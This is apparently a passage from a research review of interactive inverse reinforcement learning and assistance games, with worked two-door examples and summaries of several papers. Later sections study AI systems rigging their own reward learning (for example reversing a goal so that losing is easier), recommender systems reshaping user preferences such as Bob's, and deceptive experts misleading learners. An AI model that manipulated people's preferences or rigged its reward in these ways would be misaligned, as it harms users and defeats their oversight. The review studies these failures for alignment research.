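The learner interprets each response using the $p$ it committed to, but the expert responds to the $p$ it expects. Suppose an optimal expert in the two-door example always expects the $p$ of the previous episode. The learner starts its bisection at $p = 0.5$, which the expert expects, and the expert goes left. The learner then tries 0.75. The expert still expects 0.5 and goes left again, although the right door is now better. At 0.875 it expects 0.75 and goes right. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, the learner concludes that B is worth between 0.75 and 0.875. This excludes the true value of 0.7 from the feasible set, and later episodes can't restore it.

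Noisy experts cause a similar problem. Suppose an expert with $\beta = 5$ only half trusts the announcement and believes that $p$ lies midway between 0.5 and its real value. At $p = 1$ it goes right 56% of the time, compared with 82% for a fully informed expert. A learner that combined this with the expert's behaviour at $p = 0.5$ would place B 90% of the way from C to A. The learner would still commit to $p = 1$, so it and the expert would cooperate well. But if the learner later had to choose a door itself at $p = 0.8$, it would go left and lose 0.1.

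The obvious remedy is for the learner to announce its commitment clearly. If that isn't possible, the learner can hold each commitment for many episodes and let the expert find out from experience. This can fail because an expert that always takes the left door never sees what the switch does.

A learner could also change its policy slowly enough for the expert to keep up. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point to earlier work showing that, in games whose best commitment is easy to compute, two adapting players can reach the same outcome as a leader and an informed follower if one learns more stably than the other.

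Finally, the learner could treat the expert's belief about $p$ as another unknown. The 2017 work on the helper-AI problem showed how much an AI gains from planning around a human's mistaken model of the world, but it assumed the AI knew what the mistake was. A learner that has to infer both the belief and the reward faces a new ambiguity, because an expert that goes left at $p = 0.9$ may strongly prefer room B or may distrust the switch.

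### When the expert looks ahead

Suppose the learner has seen an optimal expert go left at $p = 0.5$ and then commits to $p = 0.6$. The left door is still better by 0.1. But if the expert goes right, the learner will conclude that room A is better than room C and set $p$ to 1 from then on. An expert that cares about later episodes would therefore go right, giving up 0.1 once to get 1 instead of 0.7 in every later episode.

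The expert has now led the learner to believe that B lies between 50% and 60% of the way from C to A, when the correct figure is 70%. This error does no harm as long as the learner only sets the switch, because $p = 1$ is the best commitment under both the true reward and the estimate. If the learner later had to choose a door itself at $p = 0.65$, it would go right and lose 0.05.

The expert in Kleine Büning and colleagues' work never does this, because it treats every episode as if it were the last. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes teaching part of the problem. In its game, a human and a robot share a reward that depends on a parameter $\theta$. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both start out knowing how likely each value is. At every step they act simultaneously and see each other's actions. Their policies may depend on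 everything that has happened so far.

A solution is a pair of policies that earns the most reward on average over the possible values of $\theta$. The human considers how each action will change the robot's beliefs, and the robot takes this into account. In interactive inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the expert's response depends only on the reward and the current commitment, so the learner can interpret the response without considering what the expert wanted the learner to believe.

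To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator that sees everything except $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a list with one action for every possible $\theta$. The human takes the action listed for the true $\theta$. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$, so the robot doesn't have to remember the whole history.

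Solving this POMDP is still hard because the coordinator has many lists to choose from at every step. With four human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $4^{10}$ lists, or more than a million.

### Why an expert demonstration is a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show the value of teaching. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

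Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Here is what happens if the robot takes the human's choice for an ordinary expert demonstration:

| The human makes | Value of the human's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert working alone would make two staples. A human who thinks about the robot makes one of each instead, giving up 0.02 and gaining 4.1. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), while an expert working alone would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

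The robot in this example assumes the human will act like an ordinary expert, but the human does better by acting differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well instead of ones that earn the most reward.

They tested this in a simulated grid with several regions that could have high or low rewards. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each trial, and then the robot acted alone from a random square. An expert demonstration went straight to the best region and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. An instructive demonstration also visited the second-best region. Across 500 random rewards, instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret, even though the robot still assumed they came from a noisy expert.

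Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the human was moderately reliable. If the robot assumes the human is perfect, many rewards would lead to the same path, so the human can't signal which of them is correct.

### Solving larger assistance games

The optimal pair of policies requires both agents to follow a plan made in advance, but nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how two independent agents would arrive at matching policies.

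A commitment by the learner solves part of this problem, since the expert then knows what it is responding to. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that in games with a common reward, either player would achieve the best equilibrium by committing first. So in principle a learner could get the full benefit of teaching by committing to a learning rule that specifies how it will react to anything the expert does. The expert would then have to plan for the whole interaction. But finding the best equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, even when the players have the same interests.

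Researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided searching through all the coordinator's lists by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. This reduced the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor. Their method also allowed for humans who aren't fully rational. In the larger problems they could now solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

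*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies had considered about ten possible rewards or fewer, in small grids with unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. It uses an environment based on Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible rewards, where an assistant helps a person build a structure that only the person has in mind. In a study with human players, the trained assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish building. Practical performance has advanced much faster than theory. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) describe such methods as effective in experiments but say that learning to play these games with a proof of optimality had remained an open problem.

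### Should the learner assume that it is being taught?

If experts sometimes teach, the learner must decide whether to interpret their actions literally or as lessons. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. A literal human pursues the reward, and a literal robot assumes this. A pedagogic human chooses actions to teach a literal robot about the reward, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is doing so.

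In one of their examples, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human always uses the grass, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the human use the pavement. If it assumes the human is literal, it assigns probability 2/3 to grass being forbidden. If it assumes the human is pedagogic, it is certain that grass is forbidden, even though the evidence supports only 2/3 if the human was literal.

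Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of overconfidence is always at least as bad as the opposite mistake. Let $U_{10}$ be the reward that a pedagogic human and a literal robot earn together. The first subscript describes the human and the second the robot, with 1 for pedagogic and 0 for literal. The four possible pairs then rank as follows:

$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}.$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, which is the purpose of teaching. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

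They checked this using demonstrations from 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible rewards. People in one group earned money only for their own points. Those in the other group also earned money for the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration, and they often visited several safe colours or walked over safe tiles repeatedly.

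As expected, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. But with people who were, it did no better than the literal robot, and if anything slightly worse. Part of the reason is that people teach in different ways. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This wasn't enough to explain the result with real people, so they must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

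Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain why with an example that has two possible rewards and three possible demonstrations. One model makes the observed demonstrations four times as likely as the other does, yet it is worse for inferring the reward behind them. It is good at predicting the demonstrations that only one of the rewards could have produced, but any reasonable model would interpret those correctly. It gets the odds wrong for the one demonstration that both rewards can produce.

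This is a good reason to keep Kleine Büning and colleagues' literal interpretation as the default in interactive inverse reinforcement learning. In the example with $p = 0.6$, the expert could successfully teach a literal learner that didn't know it was being taught.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Even an expert that thinks only about the current episode may not choose as the learner assumes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that very small worst-case deviations from the assumed behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also give conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the learner's model of the expert.

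The learner's choice of commitments affects how serious such errors are. Suppose an expert with $\beta = 5$ behaves exactly as the learner expects at $p = 0.5$, but at any other $p$ its log-odds of going right are 0.1 lower than the learner expects.

| Commitments compared | Effect of the quirk at the second commitment | Inferred difference between A and C (true value: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 and p = 0.51 | goes right 26% of the time instead of 28% | −1 |
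| p = 0.5 and p = 1 | goes right 80% of the time instead of 82% | 0.96 |

In the first row, a change of two percentage points in the expert's behaviour reverses the order of the rooms. More data wouldn't help, since the learner already knows the frequencies exactly. In the second row, the same quirk has almost no effect. Using commitments that are very different from each other therefore protects the learner from errors in its model as well as from small samples.

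*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its guarantee to an expert that acts as though its reward were slightly different from the true one, such as a person who is a little mistaken about the task. The learner then converges on the reward the expert appears to have, and its loss has an extra term proportional to how much the expert loses through the mistake. More demonstrations cannot remove this term, so the learner can at best do about as well as the expert.

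Assuming the wrong $\beta$ is a special case, since an expert with twice the assumed $\beta$ behaves like one with the assumed $\beta$ and twice the reward. The extra loss then grows with the square of the relative error in $\beta$.

The extension covers only very small mistakes. A calculation from the paper's formulas shows that the assumed $\beta$ would have to be within about 0.0005% of the true one, using the settings of the paper's experiments ($\beta = 20$ and 100 steps) and reward weights of length 1. In the two-door example, a much larger error in $\beta$ would be harmless, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

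### Replacing the model with a limit on the expert's losses

Kim and colleagues assume only that each demonstrator gives up at most $\varepsilon$ of reward, without modelling the mistakes themselves, and keep every reward function consistent with this limit. Suppose someone in the two-door example goes left at $p = 0.75$, giving up 0.05 of reward. With A at 1 and C at 0, a learner that assumed an optimal expert would conclude that B is worth at least 0.75 and rule out its true value, 0.7. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would conclude only that B is worth at least 0.65.

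Suboptimal demonstrators can provide information that optimal ones can't. At $p = 0.5$, an optimal expert's choice shows that B is worth at least the average of A and C. If a second person always goes right at $p = 0.5$ and is known to lose at most 0.2 by doing so, B's value can't exceed that average by more than 0.2. The learner then has both a lower and an upper limit on B's value without changing the environment.

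Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close this method comes to the rewards that explain an optimal expert. In the first, the remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small $\varepsilon$. The second requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out, and that these limits are tight, but it doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator. They also construct cases where the first result guarantees that their method's error is as small as desired, while two standard methods keep a fixed error. One is a maximum-entropy method, which tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and the other learns from rankings of the demonstrators.

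With this method, the difficulty is now choosing $\varepsilon$. If the limit is too loose, the learner finds out little, and if it is too strict, the learner may permanently rule out the true reward. Kim and colleagues study only a fixed environment, although a learner could also apply the inequality to each environment that its commitments induce.

### Probing human drivers

The learner can also use its influence to find out what kind of expert it has. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) did this with simulated cars in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. An autonomous car that only watches a human driver may not be able to tell whether the driver is attentive or distracted, since both kinds of driver may drive normally on an open road. Their car therefore planned movements that would make the two kinds react differently, such as nudging towards the driver's lane.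 An attentive driver makes room, while a distracted one may not react.

In a user study in a driving simulator, the car identified the driver's state significantly better by probing than by passive observation. This is direct evidence that a machine can learn about people by changing the situation they respond to. However, the car only had to distinguish between a few possibilities, and a general reward function is much harder to infer than whether someone is paying attention.

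### When the expert wants something else

If the expert's reward differs from the learner's, the learner can no longer use what it infers as its own goal. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, a 2026 paper by Mao, Liu and colleagues, allows any relationship between the two rewards. The learner sees its own reward after each action but has to infer the expert's. The method, called BISIRL, keeps an estimate of each reward and repeats these steps:

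1. It computes a joint policy for both agents from the two estimates.
2. It plays its own half against the real expert and records what happens.
3. It adjusts its estimate of the expert's reward so that the recorded behaviour becomes more likely.
4. It adjusts the estimate of its own reward in whatever direction would earn it more real reward, taking into account that this also changes what it will infer about the expert.

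The last step makes this a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The learner estimates a reward it can observe because the estimate serves as a set of controls for the joint policy. It adjusts these controls to maximise the reward the policy obtains.

Working out the exact effect of each control takes a lot of computation, so BISIRL shifts all of them slightly at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the results. For episodes of $H$ steps, this reduces the computation per update from the order of $H^2$ to the order of $H$.

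For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the paper bounds the difference in total reward between the real expert's policy and the learned version of it. After $K$ updates, this bound is proportional to $1/K^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. Neither this bound nor the $1/\sqrt{K}$ bound on the average squared gradient guarantees that the learner finds the expert's true reward.

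The derivations also compute the joint policy as though both agents were maximising the sum of the two rewards. This is a natural model for partners, but agents with conflicting goals would not behave this way.

### Results in four environments

BISIRL was tested in four simulated environments. In the first, two agents guard a target from an adversary that doesn't know which of two landmarks is the target. The second is the StarCraft battle in which both agents have the same reward. In the third, a robot and a pedestrian cross paths on the way to different destinations. In the fourth, a defender blocks connections in a network of eight machines while an attacker tries to take over the machines.

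None of the four methods used for comparison fits this problem, so the authors adapted them, in most cases by giving them extra information:

- The reference method knew both true rewards.
- A method for inferring the rewards of several agents received demonstrations generated with both true rewards.
- A version of the 2022 method of Kleine Büning and colleagues assumed that the learner and the expert shared one reward.
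- A passive method received demonstrations generated with the expert's true reward and the learner's initial guess at its own.

The table shows the learner's average total reward over ten runs.

| Environment | Both rewards known | Demonstrations from both agents | BISIRL | Shared reward assumed | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a target | 5.03 | 5.12 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.89 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
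| Robot and pedestrian | −20.22 | −20.63 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network security | −16.96 | −17.08 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL came within 5% of the reference in every environment, without knowing the expert's reward or receiving demonstrations in advance. The method that assumed a shared reward matched the reference only in StarCraft, where the assumption was true. At the crossing it did much worse, and so did the pedestrian, whose total was −38.09 compared with −12.98 for the reference.

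The two methods on the right do poorly in the first row, even though their scores look good. A good method should come close to the reference, and these two don't. The evaluation computed both agents' policies from the learned rewards and then scored them with the true ones, so the learner faced an adversary built from its own estimate, and a badly estimated adversary can be easy to beat. For the same reason, the table shows how well each method reproduced the interaction between the two agents, but doesn't directly show how much the learner would earn against the real expert.

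### When the expert has a reason to mislead

BISIRL still assumes that the expert's behaviour reflects its reward. An expert that looks ahead and whose interests differ from the learner's may do better by pretending to have a different reward. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes the simplest way to do this. The follower picks a follower type with different payoffs and behaves exactly as that type would. The leader then learns the best commitment against the imitated type instead of the real follower.

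Suppose the learner in the two-door example has its own payoffs of 1 if the expert enters room B, 0.5 for room A and 0 for room C. The expert still values room B at 0.7, room A at 1 and room C at 0. If the learner knew this, it would keep $p$ below 0.7, so the expert would go left and the learner would get 1. But if the expert goes right at every $p$ while the learner is experimenting, as if it hated room B, the learner concludes that it will never get the expert into room B and settles for $p = 1$. The expert then gets 1 instead of 0.7, and the learner gets 0.5 instead of 1.

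The learner could also guarantee itself 0.5 against an expert that tried to hurt it as much as possible, by setting $p$ to 1. This is called its maximin payoff. The two payoffs match because the expert here behaves exactly like one whose interests are the opposite of the learner's. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* cites a 2019 result for security games, where a defender commits to a way of guarding targets and an attacker responds. Under mild assumptions, the attacker's best deception is always to pretend that its interests are the opposite of the defender's, which leaves the defender with only its maximin payoff.

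This result doesn't hold in all Stackelberg games, but followers can still benefit from deception where it fails. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows how a follower can compute its best deception in general, and concludes that learning what to commit to is insecure.

The learner can defend itself by choosing a policy that accounts for the possibility that the expert is imitating another type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* defines the leader's best policy this way. In the two-door example, the learner could announce that it will set $p$ to 0.69 for any expert that always goes right. An expert that keeps pretending then gets 0.69, slightly less than the 0.7 it would get from room B by being honest.

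The learner does worse this way when the expert really does hate room B, getting 0.345 instead of 0.5. But if the two kinds of expert are equally common, it averages about 0.67, compared with 0.5 if it believes every expert.

An expert that shares the learner's reward has no reason to deceive the learner this way, since a worse commitment would give both of them less reward. It may still act against its immediate interests, as in the example with $p = 0.6$, but only when it expects this to lead the learner to make better commitments.

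## Can the learner's influence distort what it learns?

Even an honest expert responds only to conditions the learner has set. The learner's influence could therefore affect what it learns in three ways: it determines how much evidence the learner gets, may lead the learner to misread that evidence, and may change what the expert wants.

### Choosing the evidence but not the conclusion

Suppose the two-door learner knows that room A is worth 1 and room C is worth 0, and thinks room B is equally likely to be worth 0.7 or 0.3. At $p = 0.5$, an optimal expert goes left if B is worth 0.7 and right if it is worth 0.3, so one response reveals B's value. At $p = 1$, the expert goes right in both cases, so the learner learns nothing about B.

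The learner can choose between these experiments, but neither will, on average, raise its probability that B is worth 0.7. At $p = 0.5$, that probability will go to 1 or 0 with equal chance, which averages to its initial 0.5. At $p = 1$, it stays at 0.5.

The same is true of a noisy expert. With $\beta = 5$, the numbers are as follows:

| Commitment | Chance that the expert goes left | Belief in B = 0.7 after left | Belief in B = 0.7 after right | Average belief |
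|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| p = 1 | 11% | 86% | 46% | 50% |

At $p = 1$ the learner can be almost 90% sure that its belief in 0.7 will fall, but only to 46%. A rare trip to the left would raise that belief to 86%. The LessWrong article *Conservation of expected evidence* describes this trade-off, in which a high chance of weak evidence in one direction balances a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

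The general proof takes one line. For a reward $r$, a commitment $\pi^1$ and possible trajectories $\tau$,

$$\sum_\tau \mathbb{P}(\tau \mid \pi^1)\,\mathbb{P}(r \mid \tau, \pi^1) = \sum_\tau \mathbb{P}(r)\,\mathbb{P}(\tau \mid r, \pi^1) = \mathbb{P}(r).$$

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1. The prior $\mathbb{P}(r)$ doesn't depend on the commitment, because the learner's behaviour has no effect on what the reward is. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) makes the same point, that merely thinking about possible results adds no information and so should leave the prior unchanged.

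The average here is over the learner's own beliefs. Someone who knew that B was worth 0.7 could predict that the learner's belief in 0.7 would rise at $p = 0.5$. Under any commitment, a correct Bayesian learner's average belief in the true hypothesis rises or stays the same, so this predictable rise isn't a distortion.

### Reading a response in the wrong context

The guarantee fails if the learner ignores its own influence on the expert's behavior. Suppose it commits to $p = 1$ but interprets the expert's response as though $p$ were 0.5. An optimal expert goes right whatever B is worth. At $p = 0.5$, the expert would go right only if B were worth 0.3, so the learner always concludes that B is worth 0.3. If the learner had committed to $p = 0$ and made the same mistake, it would have seen the expert go left and concluded that B was worth 0.7, again regardless of its true value.

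More data makes this worse. If B is worth 0.7 and $\beta = 5$, the expert goes right 82% of the time at $p = 1$. A learner that assumes $p = 0.5$ treats each trip to the right as evidence that B is worth 0.3 rather than 0.7, at odds of about 2.7 to 1, and each trip to the left as equally strong evidence for 0.7. After eight trips to the right and two to the left, it would favour the wrong value, 0.3, by about 400 to 1.

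Kleine Büning and colleagues avoid the error by treating demonstrations as context-dependent, but this only works if the learner knows the dynamics. For example, the faulty switch leads to room A 80% of the time in one position and 30% in the other. A learner that believes the switch is perfect and aims for $p = 0.75$ actually sets $p$ to 0.675. An optimal expert that knows about the fault goes left, and the learner concludes that B is worth at least 0.75, which excludes the true value of 0.7.

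*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this weakness is general. Standard models of behaviour predict the same choices when reward moves between an action's possible next states without changing the average, as when A gains what C loses at $p = 0.5$. Under other dynamics, the same move changes the average and can change the predicted choices. A learner that assumes the wrong dynamics can therefore infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

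### Riggable and influenceable learning

A learner might also distort its evidence because it benefits from doing so. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while also trying to maximise it. An agent that can steer its learning towards a reward that is easy to earn will score well on the reward function it learns. The paper defines two conditions that limit this steering.

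In their terms, a learning process is a rule that turns a history $h$ of actions and observations into probabilities for reward functions. It is uninfluenceable if learning the reward amounts to learning a fact about the environment. Each possible environment $\mu$ then has its own probabilities for the reward, and the agent averages them according to how likely each environment is after the history:

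$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.

The running example is a child choosing between becoming a banker, which earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor, which earns 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Whether this process meets the two conditions depends on what the child believes beforehand.

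| The child's belief about the parents | Kind of process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking reveals something already settled |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Each career has a 50% chance whomever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

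Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a Bayesian learner's expected posterior equals its prior. The converse nearly holds. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour, though the set of environments may differ. The blog post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has already chosen the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child would hear each answer with the same probability as in the second row of the table.

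The two versions differ once the child gets more information. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, which makes it 90% likely that she will answer "banker". The father is still only 50% likely to give that answer, so the child can now make it more likely by asking the mother. If the diary had revealed the ghost's opinion, it would have changed the child's expectations about both parents equally.

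An unriggable process can still permit manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it does this, it is equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

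A riggable learning process can make an agent waste reward. If the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother even if doing so costs 1 under both goals, since $10 - 1$ is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it.

They also ran the example as a small gridworld in which each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopted the goal named by the first parent it reached, and stayed undecided if it asked neither. A second agent pursued the goal the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. This counterfactual definition makes the process uninfluenceable, because the agent's actual behaviour can't change what would have happened. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

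| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can already predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and goes for the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

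In the second row, the standard agent chooses not to learn. Until it asks, it counts the money at half its value, which is still far more than a doctor's reward.

### Which condition interactive inverse reinforcement learning meets

The Bayesian version of interactive inverse reinforcement learning is uninfluenceable if its assumptions hold. The expert's reward is set before the first commitment and does not change, so it is a fact about the environment. The learner must also know the dynamics, and the expert must see each commitment and choose according to the assumed model. The blog post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* calls for "bridging assumptions" of this kind, because a person's preferences are not simply facts that a learner can observe.

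The linear-programming algorithm for optimal experts doesn't compute a posterior, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Suppose the rewards of the three rooms add up to 1, all such rewards are equally likely, and the algorithm searches in a random direction. A short calculation shows that the average estimate for B after one episode is about 0.31 if the learner commits to $p = 0.5$ and 0.29 if it commits to $p = 1$, so the algorithm is technically riggable. But the learner has no reason to manipulate its estimates, because it chooses each commitment to suit its current estimate and ignores later ones.

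Researchers have disagreed about how much the uninfluenceable ideal helps in practice. *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Stuart Armstrong, 2016) argued that a learner whose goal depends on what it learns would try to make people confirm a goal that was easy to achieve. In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that this can't happen if the learner's model treats values as fixed before its first action. Such a learner either overlooks its effect on what people say, and so has no reason to try to influence them, or recognises the effect and allows for it when interpreting their answers.

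Another commenter, jessicata, illustrated this with a learner that could give someone heroin. Giving it is worth 5 if the person likes heroin and −5 if not, and the learner assigns a 40% probability to the person liking it. Under the learner's model, people report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have been given the drug. Giving the heroin has an expected value of −1, so the learner doesn't do it.

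The learner would go wrong if it used a second, accurate model to predict that anyone given heroin will ask for more, but still interpreted the request with the first model. It would then expect a request that would raise the probability of liking heroin from 40% to 73% and the expected value to about 2.3. Christiano considered such a design unusual. The posterior of Kleine Büning and colleagues doesn't have this problem because their learner uses one model for both prediction and interpretation.

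Armstrong answered that a single model can fail too. If the model assumes that people are perfectly rational, the request can be explained by a preference for heroin that people have only when someone has forced the drug on them. The learner can rule out such explanations only by restricting which rewards it considers. Kleine Büning and colleagues do this by assuming that each state's reward is the same whatever the learner commits to.

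### When the expert's preferences change

That restriction fails if the interaction changes what the expert wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by giving the person a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward function $R_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, and the AI's actions can affect both the next state of the world and the next $\theta$.

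In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time, will show him the theories if it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob would reject this policy under his original preferences but endorse it under his later ones, so no policy is best under both.

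The same thing can happen in the two-door example. Suppose the expert grows fonder of room B and values it at 1.2 after ten visits. A learner that knew this and maximised reward as the expert experienced it could set $p$ to 0 for ten episodes, losing 0.3 in each, and then gain 0.2 in every later episode. Its gains would exceed its initial loss after 15 of those later episodes. By the expert's original values, it would lose 0.3 in every episode.

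A learner that assumes the reward is fixed wouldn't plan to change it, but it could do so by accident. If it wrongly guesses that only room B is rewarding and keeps $p$ at 0, the expert keeps visiting B, and the guess gradually becomes true.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences may change:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
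| Real-time reward | Satisfaction of the preferences held at each moment | It may pay to change them |
| Final reward | Satisfaction of the preferences held at the end | It may pay even more to change them |
| Initial reward | Satisfaction of the preferences held at the start | It can prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| Natural shifts | Satisfaction of the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person improve on them |
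| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how preferences develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The next reward only | The system is less capable and may still influence people, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Outcomes that no possible preferences rate below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

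A system that optimizes for a person's initial preferences may still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Such a system would encourage him to become a poet and keep him one.

If the reward is fixed, the real-time, initial and final rewards are the same. If the reward changes, a learner that assumes it is fixed will optimize for a mixture of old and new preferences that depends on when it collected its data.

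### Why the data cannot confirm a fixed reward

An optimal expert's responses cannot contradict the assumption of a fixed reward, because a constant reward explains any behaviour. Suppose the expert goes left at $p = 0.5$ and right at $p = 0.75$, then comes to value B more and goes left at $p = 1$. The first two responses imply that A is worth at least as much as C, and the last two imply the reverse. Only constant rewards satisfy all the inequalities. A person would suspect that something had changed, but the linear-programming algorithm would keep drawing new directions to find another reward.

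Finding a sensible fixed reward that fits the expert's behavior doesn't confirm the assumption either. An expert with the true rewards goes left when $p$ is below 0.7 and right when it is above. An expert that wanted only room B below 0.7 and only room A above it would act the same way, so no experiment with the switch could distinguish the two.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that two environments can identify a reward, but the theorem has the same limit because it assumes demonstrations "for the same reward" in both. If the reward differed between them, each environment would leave its own ambiguity, and comparing the two would not resolve either one.

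The learner can at least check for lasting changes by returning to an earlier commitment. If an expert with $\beta = 5$ went right 27% of the time at $p = 0.5$ and now does so 60% of the time, something has changed. But the learner would miss a change that raised A and lowered C equally at that $p$, and a change it does see might have another cause, such as the expert becoming less reliable or learning more about its surroundings.

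*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) studies demonstrators who are still learning how to earn a fixed reward. Treating their behaviour as settled led to worse inferences. Modelling them as learners usually worked well, even if the details of the model were wrong. In several domains, demonstrators who were still learning were more informative than those whose behaviour stayed the same.

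If the reward may change, the learner needs some other restriction. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that time-varying rewards can add ambiguity at every step. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an explanation with the fewest possible reward changes. Preferring few changes is more flexible than assuming a fixed reward, but it is still an assumption.

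### Changing the options or changing the person

A natural reply is that interactive inverse reinforcement learning influences the environment's dynamics, not the expert's preferences. An expert that switches doors when $p$ rises still values the rooms as it did before. Carroll and colleagues' definition supports this distinction, because it says a system influences someone's reward if it makes $\theta$ develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't count.

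It is harder to apply this to people, whose preferences partly depend on what they experience.

 

A person who finds the door to one room unlocked every day may come to like that room or tire of it. In either case, the learner, which directly controls only the switch, changes $\theta$ by changing $p$.

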